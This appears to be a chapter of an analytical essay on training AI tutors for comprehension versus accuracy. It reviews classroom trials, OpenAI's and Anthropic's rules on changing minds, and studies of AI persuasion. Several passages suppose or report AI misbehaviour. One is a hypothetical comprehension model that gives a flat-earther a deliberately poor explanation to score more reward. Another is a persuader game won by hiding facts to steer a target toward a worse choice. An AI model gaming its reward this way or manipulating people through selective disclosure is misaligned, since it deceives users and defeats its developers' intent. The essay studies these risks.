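Three randomized trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors on learners. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 junior secondary school students in 48 math classrooms in Sierra Leone. In half of the classrooms, teachers were asked to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in those classrooms than in the others (p = 0.029). That is enough to put a typical student ahead of about 60 percent of the comparison group, though stronger students gained the most.

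Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress. It also reports that in over 90 percent of conversations students used the tutor to build conceptual understanding, not just to get answers. The test scores are much better evidence of learning than this usage figure.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, found less benefit. Students who used the practice site Khan Academy made small gains whether or not they had access to its AI tutor. They seldom used the tutor, so the trial is weak evidence of how well it explains. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Within the same course, sections with access to an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations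 lower than sections without it.

The trials differed in the students' ages, the tutors, the subjects and the outcomes, so we can't tell which difference mattered. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the lessons and made time for the tutor, which may have mattered as much as what Gemini wrote. None of the trials compared tutors trained on different rewards.

They do suggest caution about simulated students. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had also tested LearnLM 2.0, a tutoring model from Google. It gave away the answer in under 1 percent of conversations and got the highest score for teaching quality, but their simulated student's success rose by only 4.3 percentage points, less than with a model not trained as a tutor. They suggested that LearnLM might be holding back too much. The Google team that built LearnLM also ran the trial in Sierra Leone. The two results don't contradict each other, because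 the trial used a later product, Gemini's Guided Learning, and teachers helped. But a developer who had relied on the simulated student might have abandoned that style of tutoring before any children tried it.

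## What a model trained only for comprehension would lose

The AI tutors in the training experiments earned rewards for right answers or for a judge model's approval. A developer could instead train a *comprehension model*, rewarded only for what users can say about an account and its consequences. Its reward is the comprehension formula, which leaves out users' own beliefs and anything they go on to do.

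An *accuracy model* is one whose reward is the accuracy formula. That reward also ignores actions, but unlike the comprehension reward, it gives the model a reason to argue with people who are wrong.

A model trained only for comprehension would earn the same reward for two explanations that taught equally well, even if only one convinced the reader, so its training wouldn't discourage it from changing beliefs. A developer who wanted to avoid belief change would have to penalize it. The model could then earn more reward by giving a flat-earther a poor explanation of how we know the Earth is round, since a good one might change their mind.

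The reward also doesn't specify which account the model should explain, so we assume that the user's request does. None of the tutors described earlier fits the definition, so the behavior below is only what the two rewards would favor. A real model might learn something else.

### Four requests

Suppose a man who believes the Earth is flat asks for the best support for his view. The comprehension model would explain flat-Earth theory as carefully as any other. In one common version, the Earth is a disc with the North Pole at its center, and the Sun circles about 3,000 miles above it. The model might ask where someone on the equator would then see the Sun at midnight in late March. The Sun would be over the opposite side of the equator, about 12,400 miles away, so it should appear about 14 degrees above the horizon. The model is rewarded once the man can work this out. It gets no further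 reward for asking whether anyone has ever seen the Sun there, though he may think of that himself.

He may also learn more and still believe the Earth is flat. People who tried to explain science headlines believed them somewhat more afterward, so a model trained only for comprehension could strengthen a false belief even though its reward ignores belief. The accuracy model would tell him that he is wrong, which often works better than explaining the correct idea alone. But its reward would also encourage it to keep arguing until he gave in, and would be the same whether evidence or flattery convinced him.

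The second request comes from a traveler bitten by a stray dog in a country with rabies. A doctor has told him to start the vaccine at once, but he feels fine and would rather wait. Rabies usually takes weeks or months to cause symptoms. Prompt treatment nearly always prevents the disease, which is almost always fatal once symptoms begin. The comprehension model would explain this and then ask whether, on the doctor's account, still feeling well in two weeks would mean he was safe. He correctly answers that it wouldn't, but says he still isn't going for the vaccine. The model would get full reward anyway, because he has shown that he understands the explanation.

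If he doubted the doctor, the accuracy model would have a false belief to correct. But suppose he believes everything the doctor said and still hasn't had the vaccine because he is terrified of needles. All his beliefs about rabies are true, so the accuracy model has nothing left to do either. A good nurse would tell him that waiting is a mistake, ask what is stopping him and find out when the clinic closes.

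The comprehension model can be defended here, because a doctor who has made sure that a competent adult understands the risks of refusing treatment must generally respect the refusal. But the doctor can still advise against it. Most of us would think badly of a doctor who checked that we knew we might die and then gave no advice.

Suppose a sixteen-year-old has a trigonometry exam in three weeks, can't bring herself to start studying and asks for encouragement. The comprehension model might provide it, because a student who gives up won't understand much trigonometry. Whether it does depends on how long the training conversations last. If each one covers a single problem and ends with a test, as in the experiment where the tutor stopped setting independent work, the model gets no reward for encouragement that helps three weeks later.

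The accuracy model also has a problem when her belief affects her chance of passing. Suppose she has a 40 percent chance if she thinks her chance is 40 percent, and a 60 percent chance if she thinks it is 60 percent, because confidence gets her to work. Either belief would be accurate, and both have an expected score of 0.52 on the accuracy formula. Nothing in the model's objective favors the belief that would help her pass.

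Finally, suppose a lawyer wants a brief that argues only her client's side. If the reward depends on what the lawyer understands, the comprehension model would explain the case to her, including its weaknesses, and the reward would ignore the brief's effect on the judge. If the reward depends on what the judge understands, the brief would keep much of what makes a brief good, since a judge is unlikely to accept an argument he can't follow. But the reward would not encourage the model to lead with the strongest point or leave out a weak one. An accuracy model trained on the judge's beliefs would be worse for the client, because it would include damaging facts that the other side might have missed.

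### OpenAI's rule against changing minds

OpenAI once gave its models a rule that resembles the comprehension objective. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, included "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default. The assistant should "inform, not influence", while making users feel heard and their opinions respected. If the facts clashed with this, the assistant should still present them, but acknowledge that people can believe what they want.

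In the example, a user insists that the Earth is flat after the model says scientists agree it is roughly a sphere. OpenAI's ideal reply was "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" In the reply it marked as worse, the model refuses to endorse the claim and calls it a misconception that goes against well-established evidence.

Neither reply explains how anyone knows the shape of the Earth. A model trained for comprehension would have had a reason to, if the user was willing to listen. OpenAI's rule avoided persuasion in this case partly by giving up on teaching, and the comprehension objective doesn't require giving that up.

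OpenAI asked for comments on this principle in particular because it was unsure how far a model is responsible for not reinforcing misinformation, and how to determine what is factual. One early critic asked why a model should assure people that they may believe what they like, and thought it good when information changes someone's mind. The critic also objected to the ideal reply to a user who asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl twice a week. That reply describes the danger of overdose and suggests seeing a healthcare provider, which the critic saw as a roundabout way of telling the person to stop. The objection seems fair, since a reply can contain only facts and still leave the reader with one obvious conclusion.

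In February 2025, OpenAI changed its approach. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a principle called "Seek the truth together", which says models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. By October 2025, OpenAI had specified that the model must not pursue an agenda *of its own*, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis.

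That wording allows persuasion when the user asks for it. If someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", OpenAI wants the model to argue for taxes and counts a polite refusal as a violation. OpenAI also approves of a one-sided argument for limiting buildings to three stories, so the model could presumably write the lawyer's brief.

The flat-Earth example changed as well. If the user mentions that the horizon looks flat, the approved reply explains that the Earth is too large for its curve to show from the ground, and that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. If the user merely insists that the Earth is flat, the approved reply now states the facts before dropping the subject: "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!"

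In the same part of the October 2025 version, OpenAI writes that when the model points out a possible conflict with someone's long-term goals, the intention is "never to persuade the user". One of the examples is hard to reconcile with this, because the model does what a friend would do to talk someone out of quitting a job. A user who is frustrated about missing promotions plans to quit tomorrow and asks for a resignation letter. In the approved reply, the model doesn't write the letter yet. It reminds the user that they are saving for a home, warns that quitting without another income could delay this, and suggests alternatives.

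The reply may still be good, because it appeals to a goal the user had already stated. But neither the comprehension reward nor the accuracy reward would favor it for that reason. The user might already understand and believe that quitting costs money, and still need someone to bring it up at the right moment. The student who can't start studying needs similar help.

OpenAI goes further for teenagers. According to its *Model Release Notes*, under principles added in December 2025 the model should prioritize prevention and early intervention when it sees credible risks, and encourage the involvement of parents or other trusted adults. A model that follows these principles is meant to bring about an outcome, and explaining the risk is only one way to do that.

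OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values around which the company reorganized the rules, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Training only for comprehension would reward a model for strengthening the first of these abilities, but would not directly reward it for helping people choose or act. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

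Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes balanced perspectives a default that operators can turn off. The company worries that AI could degrade the process by which people form beliefs. On that view, a sound argument that convinces someone may do no harm, and training a model to be indifferent to whether it changes people's beliefs would be a crude way to protect their judgment.

### Getting people to act

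The traveler who believed his doctor and still refused the vaccine needed something other than information. There is some evidence on what gets people to act, though it comes from politics. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people in the UK to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. Across the two experiments, 14,779 people gave 17,950 responses, and the conversations lasted about seven minutes.

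People who heard the case for a petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the second experiment, they were also 6.1 points more likely to give money they had earned for charity to the organization behind the petition rather than another one.

The researchers then asked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second had eight persuasion strategies. The table shows the correlation between attitude change and signatures across these versions, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation.

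| Correlation between | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of having learned and effect on support for the petition | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Feeling of having learned and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Versions that left people feeling they had learned something were good at changing attitudes but no better at getting signatures. However, with only eight strategies, the correlation of −0.16 for signing is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6. The strategies' effects on signing were also close together, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

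The results for individual strategies are easier to interpret. In the second experiment, all eight methods increased signing. The instruction to use information about the issue had the largest effect on attitudes but the smallest on signing, which it raised by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. A model that could mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points, which is less than 50% more than the information instruction achieved.

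Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Someone who has opposed nuclear weapons for thirty years has little to learn from a chatbot about why they are bad, but may not have heard of the petition or may need a push to sign it.

The experiments can't show whether a comprehension model would get nearly as many signatures, because every model that discussed a petition had instructions to persuade the person to sign it. Information did almost as well as the other strategies, but the information-heavy version urged people to act as well as explaining the issue. A comprehension model would have explained what the petition asked for and what its supporters expected it to achieve, and would have had no reason to mention the website. Adding a group that received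 only such an explanation would show how much of the 16.2 points came from the urging.

The traveler resembles a supporter who hasn't signed. Asking him which clinic he could reach tonight and who could go with him might help him more than another fact about rabies. We should be careful with this comparison because an injection frightens people more than a web form does, and the participants were paid to sit through the conversation. But if the comparison holds even roughly, a model trained only for comprehension would leave out the part of the conversation he most needs.

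A model trained only for comprehension would also be less useful for political mobilization, unless someone instructed it to influence what people do. The strategies that might get a frightened man to a clinic also got people to sign whichever petition the researchers had assigned.

### What an instruction could bring back

Training only for comprehension would give a model no reason to persuade, but the model could still do so. If it were built from an ordinary language model, it would have learned from plenty of persuasive writing in pre-training. It could also change many beliefs just by informing people, as the model in the conspiracy experiment did. It is unclear how much more persuasive it would become if a user told it to convince someone.

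Comprehension training might even add to the model's abilities. To teach the traveler, the model has to discover that he takes feeling well as a sign that he is safe, which a persuader would also want to know. Psychologists call the ability to understand people's behavior through their beliefs and desires *theory of mind*. If persuasion depends on using this ability to plan what to say, training a model to understand learners would also train it to persuade.

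*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows how each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The target lacks four of these nine facts.

In an invented example that follows the game's rules, the target cares about safety and trust but not speed. She knows that proposal C improves safety, but not that it damages trust, that A improves safety, or that B improves both safety and trust. At first she prefers C, but she would choose B if she knew everything. To win her over to A, the persuader has to tell her that A improves safety and C damages trust, and keep quiet about B.

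A teacher would need to know as much as a persuader about what the listener knows and cares about, but would use that knowledge to tell her all four facts. In this game, persuading the listener means getting her to make a worse choice than she would if she understood the proposals.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its preference only when new facts justified it. Sometimes the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and sometimes the persuader had to ask or infer it before planning what to reveal. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 excelled when it could see this information and did no better than chance when it couldn't. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

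The next two experiments used human targets, who played the role of the program in one and acted on their own views in the other. Although o3 had failed the planning test, it persuaded these targets better than people did. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade by means other than planning, such as rhetoric.

De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, found a related gap between persuasion and comprehension in language models that debated people. The models argued coherently and changed the beliefs of both their opponents and the audience, but they could not show that they understood the deeper structure of the debates, such as how good an argument was or whether any premises supported it. "Comprehension" here means the model's own grasp of the debate, not the listener's. Failing to grade an argument also doesn't prove that a model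 lacks all understanding of it, since it is possible to debate well without judging arguments well.

Both studies suggest that persuasion requires less skill than teaching, which weakens the hope that a model trained only for comprehension would be a poor persuader. Such a model would need no special insight into its listeners to persuade them, and its general training would already have supplied plenty of facts and rhetoric.

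The evidence is weaker on whether comprehension training would make the model *more* persuasive. Information about the participant added little to a model's persuasive effect in the 2025 experiments on British political opinion, so knowing one's listener may not matter much. But o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when it could see what the target knew and valued, and a tutor that has learned to ask good questions might get that information itself. The o3 result may be out of date, since OpenAI scheduled the model for retirement from ChatGPT in August 2026 and newer models may be better at planning.

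A developer could settle this by training one of two copies of a model for comprehension, then instructing both to argue for the same claims. If the trained copy changed people's beliefs more, comprehension training would have made it a better persuader. If the two did equally well, leaving belief change out of the reward would have made no difference to the model's ability to persuade on request. To prevent users from turning the tutor into a persuader, the developer would have to train it separately to refuse instructions to persuade. A model that refused all such instructions would also refuse to write the lawyer's brief.
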